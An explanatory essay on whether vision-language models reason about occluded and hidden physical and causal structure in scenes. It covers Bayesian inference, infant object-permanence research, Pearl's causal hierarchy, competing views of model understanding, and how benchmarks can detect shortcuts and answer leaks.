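# Do vision-language models reason about the physical and causal structure of scenes they cannot fully see, and how can this be tested?

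## What it means to reason about something unseen

Reasoning about something unseen means working out a fact about a scene from evidence that does not show the fact itself. For example, someone looking for a parcel that holds a yoga mat in a crowded mail room can rule out anything the size of a shoebox, and any long carton that weighs almost nothing. Half a surname on a torn label may then settle which parcel it is. *What's in the Box?* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar search to introduce this ability, which people use all the time, mostly without noticing.

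People can now ask vision-language models (VLMs) the same kind of question. These programs take images or video together with text and answer in text, and some also take sound. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are VLMs. Someone can give one a photograph of the mail room and ask which box could hold the mat.

The photograph does not show the mat because the cardboard box blocks the view. This is occlusion, in which one thing partly or fully blocks the view of another. The mat's location is a hidden state, meaning a fact about the scene that no image, frame or sound shows directly. Hidden states can also exist without occlusion. For example, the box's weight is a hidden state in a still photograph, even though nothing blocks the view of the box.

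### How much of the thing is in view

*SceneFunRI* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of visibility. At the easiest level, the object, such as a car, a person or a box, is in full view.

An object is partially occluded when something covers part of it, as when one parked car overlaps another. People still see the farther car as whole, continuing behind the nearer one. Psychologists call this amodal completion, which means working out the covered parts of an object or pattern. This ability appears early in life. Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, showed four-month-olds an object whose top and bottom were visible while a nearer object covered its middle. When the two ends moved together, the infants later reacted as if they had been watching one connected object rather than two pieces with a gap between them.

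Under full occlusion with indirect cues, the object is completely hidden but has a visible effect. For example, a person behind a wall may cast a shadow that extends past the wall's edge. A reflection of a hidden object is also an indirect cue.

The last case is an object that is fully hidden and leaves no trace in the picture, so the viewer has only context to go on. One of Chen and colleagues' tasks is to unplug the lamp on a side table when the socket is out of sight. The viewer has to infer where the socket is from general knowledge (lamps have cords, cords run to sockets, sockets are often behind furniture) and from the layout of the room. Even for people, this context narrows the search but doesn't pinpoint the object. When the task was to mark a region that contained the hidden target and took up less than a quarter of the image, people succeeded 66% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash, the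 best of the sixteen models that Chen and colleagues tested, succeeded 15% of the time.

Real scenes do not fit neatly into four categories. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026), a set of 2,000 robot tasks, measures occlusion by how much of the target is hidden from the main camera. A robot's model can locate an object from its visible part when only a little is covered, but has to rely on common sense and spatial reasoning when most of it is.

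### Weighing incomplete evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how to draw conclusions from evidence that does not settle the matter. In words: take how probable each explanation was beforehand, multiply it by how probable that explanation makes the evidence, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. For an explanation H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing this evidence if H is true. Calculating the left-hand side for every explanation being considered gives the posterior, the probabilities of those explanations given the evidence.

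Suppose a yoga mat is in one of two closed boxes, one long and one short, and each box is equally likely before we consider the mat's size. Rolled mats vary in size, so suppose also that a mat of unknown make would fit the long box with probability 0.9 and the short box with probability 0.2 (these numbers are invented). Multiplying each by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.45 for the long box and 0.10 for the short one. Dividing 0.45 by the total, 0.55, gives the long box a posterior probability of about 82%.

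Now someone shakes the short box and it gives a soft thump. Suppose the thump has probability 0.6 if the mat is in the short box and 0.2 if something else is. The long box's figure falls to 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09 and the short box's to 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06. The posterior for the long box drops to 60%, so it is still the better guess but much less certain.

The arithmetic depends on size and sound being independent evidence once the mat's location is fixed. Ying and colleagues make the same assumption, as an approximation, in the Bayesian program they compared with people in a box-guessing experiment. With several objects, each explanation has to specify where all of them are, since a mat in the long box leaves less room there for a pillow. Bayes' rule provides a standard for the answer but doesn't specify how a person or a model arrives at one.

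Sometimes it is useful to ask what the evidence establishes, which is a simpler question than how probable each possibility is. *Seeing Parts, Reasoning about Worlds* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a photograph of a tabletop with two objects of the same category in view and a third object hiding part of the surface. We can conclude that there are at least two objects of that category, but not that there are exactly two, because another could be in the hidden region.

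One definition uses possible worlds, meaning complete scenes that fit everything observed so far. A claim is true if it holds in all of them and false if it holds in none. If it holds in only some, the right answer is "cannot be determined". Another photograph can rule out worlds but cannot add any, and a duplicate rules out none.

"Cannot be determined" is the right answer when the evidence doesn't settle the question, however confident the answerer feels. Wang and colleagues built 4,800 groups of scenes in which every scene in a group gives the same starting view but hides different objects, so no model, however skilled, could use that view to tell them apart. A model that gives an exact number from that view is guessing, even if it is sometimes right.

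### Physical structure, and what infants know of it

Physical structure largely determines which hidden arrangements are more probable: size, solidity, support, containment and persistence. A rigid object longer than a box in every direction cannot be inside it. Two solid things cannot occupy the same space, a parcel with nothing under it falls, and whatever is inside a box moves with the box. Psychologists refer to persistence as object permanence, which means treating an object as still existing, in a definite place, after it goes out of sight.

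The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that infants at first do not understand that hidden objects still exist. If a toy is covered with a cloth in front of a young infant, the infant does not try to lift the cloth, even though it can lift and grasp things. Infants begin to search at about nine months, which Piaget took as the first sign that they understand the toy is still there.

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, suspected that the search task was at fault because it requires an infant to combine two actions, so they designed a test that involved only looking. A hinged screen repeatedly swung up from the floor and over, like a drawbridge, through 180 degrees until infants of about five months lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it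 at 120 degrees and came back. In the impossible event, the screen rotated the full 180 degrees as though the box were gone. The experimenters created this illusion with a one-way mirror and a second screen.

The impossible event repeated the movement the infants were already bored with, so an infant who had forgotten the box should have looked longer at the shorter swing, which was new. The 21 infants instead looked longer at the impossible event. To test whether infants simply preferred big swings, Baillargeon and colleagues showed 22 others the same movements with the box off to one side, out of the screen's path. That group had no overall preference, though the infants who saw the full swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials.

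Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, extended the finding to younger infants with the drawbridge method. Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994), in *Early knowledge of object motion*, found that infants of 6 and 10 months expect a moving object to follow a connected, unobstructed path after it goes out of sight.

Researchers still disagree about how much can be inferred from infants looking longer at an event. In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) pooled 76 studies of early physical and psychological reasoning, with 1,899 infants between 3 and 12 months old. Infants looked about two seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. The effect is real but modest, and it may be somewhat inflated, because one check for publication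 bias found signs of it, though another did not. Visual novelty alone had an effect of similar size, but different factors predicted the two effects, which is evidence against the view that infants are only reacting to new sights.

Paulus (2022) argued that researchers should stop using the violation-of-expectation method. Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, measured the pupils of 9- to 10-month-olds and found no clear sign of surprise across four kinds of impossible event. But they tested only 21 infants and measured pupil size rather than looking time, so their result does little to change the pooled estimate. Infants probably have some grasp of hidden objects well before nine months, though the exact age and the richness of that grasp remain unsettled.

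### Causal structure and three kinds of question

Causal structure is what caused what. For example, a fall dented the corner of a parcel, or a mat made a thump by hitting the side of a box. Physical and causal structure often occur together. It is a physical fact that one box rests on another, and a causal fact that the upper box would fall if someone pulled out the lower one.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divided causal questions into those about association, intervention and counterfactuals. In *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning*, Hoang and Hasan (2026) ask one question of each kind about the same photograph of a beach. What colour is the leftmost umbrella? What would happen to the umbrellas if a strong wind blew from the mountains? How would the scene have differed on a holiday weekend?

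Association covers what a person can learn by looking. Pearl writes it as P(y | x), the probability of y given that one has observed x. Strictly, it concerns how things go together. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's scheme, gives the example of a customer who buys toothpaste being more likely to buy floss. Tests of VLMs usually also count plain description, such as the umbrella's colour, as association.

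Intervention differs from association because it concerns the effect of doing something, written P(y | do(x)). A shop cannot tell from its past sales records what would happen if it doubled its price, because customers would react to the change.

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened if one part of a past event had been different. Suppose a courier dropped a box and the vase inside broke. Would the vase have survived if the courier had held on? The answer must take into account what actually happened, because the break is evidence about how well the vase was packed. The notation is P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have occurred if x had, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred.

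Anyone who can answer the counterfactual questions about a system can also answer the other two kinds, but the reverse does not hold. For example, observations alone do not determine the effects of actions. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved both points in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* for almost every system that can be described as a set of causal mechanisms.

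VLMs learn from text as well as pictures, and text is full of reports of what happened when somebody intervened, for example by pulling out the bottom box. The theorem concerns what can be determined from one kind of data, so it does not imply that VLMs cannot answer questions about interventions.

A question also does not always require the kind of reasoning its wording suggests. Hoang and Hasan's reference answer to the holiday weekend question is that the beach would be more crowded, with fewer umbrellas visible. Anyone who knows that beaches fill up on holidays could say most of that without looking at the photograph.

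### Right answers from habit

The holiday answer is close to being a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on a test without using the structure the test is meant to measure. Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a bicycle and asked whether the front wheel is visible. The model can find the wheel in the picture, or it can rely on the fact that bicycles have front wheels. Both methods give the answer "yes" on an ordinary photograph, so testing the model on more ordinary photographs would not show which one it uses.

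*MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether VLMs notice when an essential part of an object is missing. It uses 452 images edited from 175 photographs of everyday objects, each with one essential part removed, such as a bicycle's wheel, a mug's handle or an aircraft's tail fin. Nine VLMs released in 2026 correctly answered 94% to 100% of the questions about the intact photographs. On the edited images, they reported the part as not visible only 40% to 70% of the time, compared with 98% for people. On average the models missed about half the removals, and every model called the missing part "clearly visible" more often than "hard to see".

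These parts were visibly missing, which ought to be easier to detect than a hidden state. The models caught some of the removals, so they evidently don't answer from habit alone. But they rely on habit enough that a high score on intact photographs is weak evidence that a model used the image.

Relying on habit can be reasonable. When a socket is out of sight, the knowledge that sockets are often behind furniture is the right prior to use in Bayes' rule. Inference differs from a shortcut in that the answer changes when the evidence changes. In the example of the two boxes, someone who has only learned that mats go in long boxes will be as sure of the answer after the thump as before it.

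Removing the evidence altogether is a cruder check. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports a test in which three VLMs answered questions about three-dimensional scenes with every image removed. Many of the scores that held up came from a model repeating one answer that was common in the test.

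## Four views on whether the models reason

A model's right answer about what is inside a closed box does not show how the model reached it. Researchers explain such answers in four main ways, which lead them to expect different results from the next test. Some hold that VLMs match patterns from their training data. Others hold that the models can reason about hidden things, or could learn to, but that weak vision, weak memory or the need to use words gets in the way. Many cognitive scientists think this kind of reasoning needs an explicit model of the scene that a person or a program can run forward like a simulation and also work backwards from. Some researchers think the argument is confused because "reasoning" covers several abilities. A researcher can hold more than one of these views, and people often cite the same experiment as evidence for two of them.

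### Matching patterns

The pattern-matching view is that language models, which produce the answers in most VLMs, predict text well because they have learned which words tend to appear together. They learn mainly by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in huge amounts of text, and this task does not explicitly require them to work out what the text is about. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, reject this view but grant that it is the simplest explanation available. In the extreme case, a model would resemble "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that seems intelligent because it looks up every reply in an enormous table. A more realistic version is that the models have learned many rules of thumb, each based on a shallow correlation.

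Such rules could let a model answer many questions about causes. People have written often about wind and beach umbrellas, so a model could write that a strong wind would topple the umbrellas without representing any force. Hoang and Hasan suspect that most VLMs do this. In their experiment, most models explained causes well in prose but did badly when they first had to write out a bare causal chain (wind, force on the umbrellas, umbrellas falling). Hoang and Hasan argue that people form an idea of how things are related before they put it into words, so a model that had the relations should be able to list them. Their argument is weakened because the models often returned blank or malformed chains, which may show trouble with the format rather than with causes.

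The other half of the case is that VLMs often fail when the structure of a scene changes. William Yijiang Li and his co-authors tested them on conservation, for example that the amount of water stays the same when it is poured from a wide glass into a narrow one. They paired each video with a nearly identical one in which the amount did change. In *Interview with William Yijiang Li* (Smith, 2026), Li said that models that did well when the amount stayed the same often failed when it changed. A model that had only learned that amounts usually stay the same would produce this result without following the pouring.

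Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) argue in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* that high test scores are weak evidence of reasoning. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer, and when they removed that cue, BERT did little better than chance. Larger models may pick up correlations too subtle for any person to notice, and Mitchell and Krakauer think it possible that every test contains some.

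### An ability that something holds back

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman suspected that Piaget's search task failed to show what infants knew, and some researchers now make a similar argument about AI models.

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) compare a language model to a jury whose members have uneven skills and no foreman. They argue that a model contains many mechanisms working in parallel, and that a sound one can fail to determine the answer for several reasons. It may never activate, or it may work from a garbled version of the problem. Less reliable mechanisms may outweigh it. The model may also have to answer before it has done enough computation, in which case letting it write out reasoning text first can help.

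One of their examples is a small network that learned to predict the turns of Manhattan taxis. When researchers forced it to take detours, it made moves that the streets do not allow, and they concluded that it had not learned the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a third colleague later recovered an accurate map from the network's internal activity. They traced the errors to a separate mechanism that tracks the taxi's position on the map.

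Perception is the most obvious possible cause of VLMs' failures, since a model that misjudges the size of a box may still reason well from that wrong premise. Memory is another possible cause. Yijiang Li named continuous tracking of objects as the key bottleneck in his experiment, so his results fit this view about as well as they fit pattern matching. On whether models can learn the missing skill, Hoang and Hasan found one model that wrote causal chains about as well as prose. They concluded that current kinds of VLM can do this, depending on their design and early training. Extra training on chains did little for the models that had started out badly.

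Both views so far can be made to fit almost any result. Someone who believes the models match patterns can attribute a success to a correlation nobody has spotted, and someone who believes they have a hidden ability can attribute a failure to an obstacle. To test pattern matching, its proponents should say beforehand which change to the scene will break the model's performance. Proponents of a hidden ability should name the obstacle beforehand, remove it and show that the answers improve. Queloz and Beckmann cite a case of the second kind, in which language models were failing to balance parentheses and researchers restored nearly perfect accuracy by strengthening the reliable mechanisms already inside them. For a VLM, a rough equivalent is to supply a correct description of everything visible and ask about the hidden object again.

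### Whether words are the right medium

Most VLMs turn an image into tokens and pass them to a language model, which in thinking mode then reasons in sentences. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, argue that this gives language too large a role. They treat language as a form of compression that relies on a codebook shared by speaker and listener. The word "car" takes a few bytes, and the listener fills in what a car looks like from memory, so no two people picture quite the same car. They compare this to a parlour game in which one person draws a picture from another's description. The drawing is close enough for a third person to guess the subject, but it never matches the original.

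The details that are lost are the ones that distinguish this scene from others like it, and questions about hidden things often depend on those details. For example, no one can tell from "a carton next to a wall" whether the gap behind the carton is wide enough for an umbrella.

Xie and Alanwar also argue that thinking does not need language. People with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their language, can still do arithmetic and reason about other people's minds. Some models that reason in images, or in internal states they never turn into words, beat models that reason in sentences on several tasks. Xie and Alanwar would therefore have a system use language only to take requests and give answers. They acknowledge that people could then no longer check the reasoning by reading it.

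Other researchers think text preserves more than this suggests. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has called text a projection of the world. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) reports his example of a detective story, where a model needs some understanding of the facts, lies and motives in the particular plot to predict the ending accurately, because a stock guess such as the butler is unreliable. Xie and Alanwar themselves cite evidence that people born blind learn from language what animals look like, and agree with sighted people about most features other than colour.

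The objection to language also applies more to written reasoning than to image tokens, which are lists of numbers and can carry detail that a caption would lose. Even a sparse description is sometimes enough. The program that Ying and colleagues built for their box-guessing game reduces each scene to a short list of objects, sizes, weights and materials, yet its guesses were closer to people's than those of Gemini 2.0 Flash were, an older VLM that received the whole video. A description is enough if it keeps the facts the question depends on, but it is hard to know in advance which facts those are.

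### Simulating the scene

People can tell at a glance whether a stack of dishes will topple. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people do this with an "intuitive physics engine", a mental process similar to the software that moves objects in a video game. In their account, the process is approximate, and it uses probabilities because the viewer never has all the information.

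Here is how that works for the dishes. The viewer cannot see precisely where each dish sits, so the engine starts from one guess at the positions that is consistent with the image, lets simulated gravity act on it, and notes whether the stack falls. Then it does the same with another guess, and another. The share of runs in which the stack falls is the estimated probability that it will:

P(falls | image) ≈ [f(S₁) + f(S₂) + … + f(Sₖ)] / k

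Each S is one guess at the true arrangement, k is the number of runs, and f(S) is 1 if the stack falls in that run and 0 if it stays up. If the stack falls in seven runs out of ten, the estimate is 70%. This also explains why a stable but precarious stack looks about to fall, because small errors in the guessed positions make it fall in most runs. Battaglia and colleagues found that a single model of this kind fitted people's judgements on five tasks and reproduced several of people's illusions and biases.

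The same engine can also be used to infer hidden properties from what someone saw. Suppose a closed box slides across a table after a push. For each weight the box might have, the engine predicts how far it should slide. Comparing those predictions with the actual distance supplies the term P(E | H) in Bayes' rule, so the weights whose predictions match become more probable. Researchers call this inverting the model. *Galileo* (Wu, Yildirim and colleagues, 2015) used a three-dimensional physics engine in this way to infer properties such as mass and friction from videos of real objects.

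Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT is an author of both papers, and Ying and colleagues' box program comes from the same circle of researchers. It considers every way of distributing the objects among the boxes and scores each one against the sizes and sounds. It still uses an explicit model of the scene but does hardly any simulation. Its physics is reduced to checking whether the objects would fit, and a trained classifier judges the sounds. Ying and colleagues explain that earlier models based on physics engines needed a lot of hand-built detail to work, and that researchers mostly tested them on vision alone in artificial scenes.

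Tobias Gerstenberg's group at Stanford applies the approach to causes. In *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, Gerstenberg (2024) argues that judging what caused an event requires a mental model that can generate the event, a way to change something in that model, and the ability to simulate what follows. Suppose ball A hits ball B, and B rolls through a gate. To decide whether A caused this, a person mentally removes A, keeps everything else the same, and imagines where B would have gone. The imagined path is uncertain, so the model adds small random disturbances to B's motion and repeats the simulation. If B misses the gate in three runs out of four, the model gives a 75% probability that A was the cause.

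According to a rival theory, people judge causation from the forces actually at work, without imagining alternatives. Gerstenberg counters it with two animations. In both, A strikes B in exactly the same way and B misses the gate, but in one, an obstacle would have stopped B anyway. People say that A prevented B from going through the gate only when no obstacle would have stopped it. The forces in the collision are identical, so they cannot explain the difference in judgements.

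None of this settles whether a machine has to work the same way. Brenden Lake and colleagues argued that it does, at least if it is meant to think like people. According to *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2025), they held that intuitive theories of physics and psychology must be expressed explicitly in Bayesian terms, and that learning them from scratch would not do. But the evidence for simulation in people can be read another way. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* notes that rules could do about as well, provided they cover physical behaviour that holds across many kinds of scene. And the taxi network acquired its map of Manhattan without anyone building one in. The safer form of the view is that a system needs some internal model of the scene that it can run and revise, wherever that model came from.

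### Learning to simulate from video

Another group of researchers agrees that machines need a simulator but expects them to learn it by watching. The best known is the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun. In a 2022 essay quoted by Mitchell and Krakauer, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". LeCun proposes a world model instead, an internal representation of a scene that a system can run forward to predict what happens next. A network can learn one without text by predicting the missing or future parts of videos.

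This training should help networks handle hidden objects. When a ball rolls behind a screen, a network that keeps some record of the ball's position and speed will predict the next second better than one that doesn't. LeCun prefers systems that predict an abstract summary of the scene rather than every pixel, since no one can foresee how every leaf on a tree will move. Researchers can compare a network's prediction errors on possible and impossible events, much as Baillargeon and colleagues compared how long infants looked at them.

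LeCun and Sutskever both think that learning to predict data forces a system to model whatever produced the data, but they disagree about whether text contains enough information for this. The pattern-matching objection applies to both views. A video network could make correct predictions for most balls that pass behind a screen by learning that they tend to come out on the other side.

### Several abilities, measured separately

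Queloz and Beckmann observe that in people the signs of understanding usually go together. Someone who can explain a procedure can normally carry it out, spot mistakes in it and say what would happen if a step changed. Language models are more likely to have some of these abilities without the others, because different mechanisms may support them. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment in which GPT-4o, an older model, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a poem that rhymed "out" with "soft", and then correctly denied that the two words rhyme. Similarly, a VLM could explain object permanence well and still lose track of a ball that goes out of view.

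The 2021 essay *The Singleton Fallacy* argues that much of the debate rests on the false assumption that understanding is a single, uniform thing that a system either has or lacks. It proposes that language models acquire one kind, a structural understanding of language, and argues that there is no theoretical reason why this should not count as understanding.

The design of some VLM experiments reflects this view. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested physical, causal and psychological reasoning separately, and began each test with simple questions about what the image showed, so that they could tell a failure to see from a failure to reason. Hoang and Hasan distinguish whether a model mentions only things that are in the picture from whether it relates them correctly. Extra training on causal chains did not change the models' tendency to invent objects, which Hoang and Hasan take as a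 sign that separate mechanisms handle what exists and how things relate.

Scoring each ability separately shows which part of a model to fix. But finding a parcel in a mail room takes several abilities at once. A model could pass a test of each and still fail to use them together, so testers also have to test the combination.

### Can pattern recognition amount to understanding?

The four views build on an older philosophical argument about whether a system that only recognises patterns, however reliably, could understand anything. Mitchell and Krakauer reviewed this argument when the leading models were text-only systems such as GPT-3. In a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in natural-language processing, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

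Mitchell and Krakauer's account of human understanding is close to the simulation view. They say people understand things through concepts, which are mental models that contain causal knowledge. These models are compact, need little data, and support prediction, counterfactual reasoning, deliberate experiments and explanation. They use astronomy to show how such understanding grows, from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses to Newton's gravity. They thought the language models of 2022 lacked these abilities, apart from "limited sparks". But they left open whether correlations on a large enough scale could produce the same abilities, and asked whether it would still make sense to call them shortcuts if they did. They suggested that this might be a new, nonhuman kind of understanding.

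*Understanding Understanding* (2024) criticizes Mitchell and Krakauer's survey for offering no definition of understanding and no way to evaluate it, and proposes a framework based on questions, answers and explanations. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) distinguishes intelligence from the new capabilities a system can gain as it grows. It defines intelligence as solving problems with ever less effort and time, summed up as "less is more". A model that answers correctly after enormous effort would have the capability but might not be intelligent by this definition.

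Some sceptics think no amount of skill with words is enough for understanding. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. *Language writ large* makes a related argument, that language models lack the sensorimotor grounding through which people connect words to things. These sceptics would accept a connection between words and the world through the senses and, for some of them, through action as well. VLMs partly meet this requirement, since they take in images and sometimes sound. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* treats understanding as a matter of degree and rates that of current multimodal models as shallow.

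At the other end, some philosophers think only competence matters. Queloz and Beckmann name Robert Brandom, who holds that understanding is practical mastery, and Philipp Koralus. These philosophers would accept reliable success across varied conditions as enough, whatever produces it. Queloz and Beckmann reply that nobody observes all of that competence. A patient choosing a surgeon sees a small part of the surgeon's record, mostly from routine cases, and needs some reason to expect success in an unusual one. People look for understanding because it gives them that reason.

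Their main argument against dismissing models as "only pattern matching" is that the label doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust an answer. When a doctor asks a model to diagnose a puzzling case, the model may be using patterns that follow the causes of the disease or patterns that follow the wording of the notes. She needs to know which kind produced the diagnosis. They argue that this is the same distinction as the one between understanding and parroting.

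The argument is persuasive about why people need the distinction, but it does not show which side of it a given model falls on. To find out, Queloz and Beckmann look inside the models. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a pregnant patient and asked what else to check, and the model suggested visual disturbances. The researchers traced its internal activity and found that the suggestion passed through a representation of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When they suppressed that representation, the model instead suggested checking a symptom of a rival diagnosis.

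Queloz and Beckmann would say, roughly, that a model understands a given case if it has internal machinery that mirrors the relevant structure of the subject, the case engages that machinery correctly, and the machinery controls the answer. That machinery can include rules of thumb. Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of about 92 with a separate rule that the last digit must be 5. Neither is enough alone, but together they give 95. So finding a rule of thumb inside a model does not prove that the model lacks understanding.

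The standard is hard to apply because it requires access to a model's internals, which the companies behind the leading VLMs rarely give to outsiders. Most of the evidence so far comes from small or text-only models. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*, would drop the contrast between genuine understanding and pattern matching. They argue that models build their own kind of understanding from text, and that it is a mistake to demand that it match the human kind.

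Testers can leave much of this dispute unresolved when they ask models about hidden objects. They can change the evidence in a particular scene and check whether the model's answers change accordingly, without access to the model's internals.

### Where the views make different predictions

The predictions below are the sharpest form of each view, and few people would sign up to a whole column.

| Point at issue | Matching patterns | Ability held back | Explicit simulation | Separate abilities |
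|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining evidence from sight, sound and words | The most familiar cue decides the answer, and a conflicting cue changes little | Models combine cues well once they perceive each one correctly | Good combination requires weighing whole arrangements of objects against all the cues | Skill with single cues says little about skill in combining them |
| Locating hidden things | Models name the usual place even when this scene rules it out | Models find the right place once they have the visible layout right | Success depends on testing possible places against the geometry of the scene | Naming a plausible place and pointing to it come apart |
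| Seeing against inferring | Errors remain after someone supplies the missed clues | Supplying the clues removes most errors | Clues help only a system that can work out their consequences | The mix of the two kinds of error varies by model and task |
| Tracking objects that disappear | Models fail when an object does something unusual out of sight | More frames, or written notes of each position, bring large gains | Success requires a lasting record of each object that the system updates | A model can explain object permanence and still lose the object |
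| Representing the hidden object internally | Probes find what is typical, not what is true of this scene | Probes find the right location even when the answer is wrong | Reliable answers go with an internal state the system can run forward | Probes find some hidden facts and miss others |
| Predicting the effects of interventions | Answers are right for familiar actions and wrong when this scene reverses the usual outcome | Answers improve with a clearer view or more time to think | Answers are reliable only when the system simulates the altered scene | Scores for describing, predicting and counterfactual questions diverge |

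## How a test can tell reasoning from shortcuts

Any test of these predictions needs a hidden fact that the tester knows and the model cannot see. The simplest way to get one is to put an object, such as a yoga mat, in one of two boxes, close both, film them, and record which box holds it. Computer-generated scenes make this easier, because the program that draws a scene already stores the position of every object.

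Photographs and videos from the web look more like ordinary life than scenes built for a test, but often nobody knows what the hidden parts contained, so testers have to rely on people's judgement. For *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had annotators write questions about things that an image or silent video implies without showing, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Three more people, one after another, had to approve each question and its answer, and 522 of 3,466 questions passed. Most rejections came at the first review, usually because a question tested only eyesight or had more than one reasonable answer. Reviewers who all agree can still share a wrong assumption, so an answer key based on their judgement is less reliable than one from a scene the testers built.

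### How far the evidence settles the question

A test must also provide enough evidence to answer its question. If two identical cups swap places between consecutive video frames, no viewer can tell, so *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) limits each cup's movement between frames to less than half the smallest gap between cups.

Evidence often leaves more than one answer possible. After the thump in the two-box example, the long box was only 60% likely to hold the mat, so someone who reasons perfectly will pick it and be wrong in about four such cases out of ten. No model can expect to do better than 60% on these items, yet a tester who only counted right answers would think that score mediocre. It is better to compute the posterior for each item, as Ying and colleagues' program does for their boxes, ask the model for its own probabilities, and compare the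 two.

Test questions can also seem hard because they are faulty. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on 23,250 questions from 18 widely used vision benchmarks. There were 695 questions that no model ever got right. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 27.8% had a defect, such as a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question.

### Removing leaks

A leak is anything that gives away the answer without the evidence the question is about. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for leaks in 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks by giving models more of each item in stages. The models started with only the answer options, then got the question, then the answers to other questions in the same benchmark. Next they got a single frame or written captions of the frames, and finally the frames in shuffled order or a tenth of the video. A benchmark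 "broke" at the earliest stage where a model came within five points of the score that Gemini 3.5 Flash got from frames of the whole video in order.

Of the 115 benchmarks, 35 broke without any visual input: 17 on the options alone, 13 more on the question and 5 on the other answers. Another 27 broke on a frame or captions and 15 on shuffled or partial video. The other 38 did not break on any of these tests. The share that broke without visual input rose from 19% for benchmarks released through 2024 to 34% for those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suspect that this is because developers now use language models to write the questions.

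A benchmark can also break because it is too hard. If a model with the full video scores near chance, a model that sees only the options will score almost as well, and breaks at the options stage were most common where this happened. The shuffling result is harder to explain this way. On 51 benchmarks, models kept a median 96% of their score when the frames were out of order. A ball's path depends on the order of the frames, so a benchmark where shuffling barely lowers the score cannot measure tracking.

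*Grounding Video Reasoning in Physical Signals* (2026) points out that the wording of a question about pouring, sliding or a collision may narrow down the event so much that a model can answer without finding it in the video. For example, the question "Where does the water go after the glass tips over?" reveals that the glass tips over.

### Testing without the image

A blind baseline measures the combined effect of the leaks in the text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six popular benchmarks without the images or videos, and did not tell them that anything was missing. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. On a separate set of questions with no images, models described the absent picture in confident detail more than 60% of the time, which Asadi and colleagues call a mirage. They also trained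 a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On questions it had not seen, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The 70% to 80% figure overstates the problem somewhat, because it includes lucky guesses. MMMU-Pro, one of the six benchmarks, has questions with four options, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with the images and 47.9% without them, so it kept 63% of its score. Counting only the points above chance, it kept 22.9 of 51.0, or 45%, which is still a lot for a test of vision.

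Luck also affects attempts to remove questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models answered correctly without the image, which eliminated 77% of a microscopy benchmark with five options per question. Three models guessing independently would have eliminated about 49% of it (1 − 0.8³) even if no question leaked its answer. Yuan and colleagues used a filter less sensitive to luck. They asked five models each question eight times without the image, and removed it if the average accuracy was above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions. This still removed 40.7% of the question pool. Average accuracy without the image was 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro.

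The blind baseline score also depends on the prompt. GPT-5.1 scored lower when testers told it there was no image and asked for a best guess than when they asked the question as though an image were attached. Testers often use only the first version, which can make a benchmark look less vulnerable to shortcuts than it is. It would be safer to run both and report the higher score.

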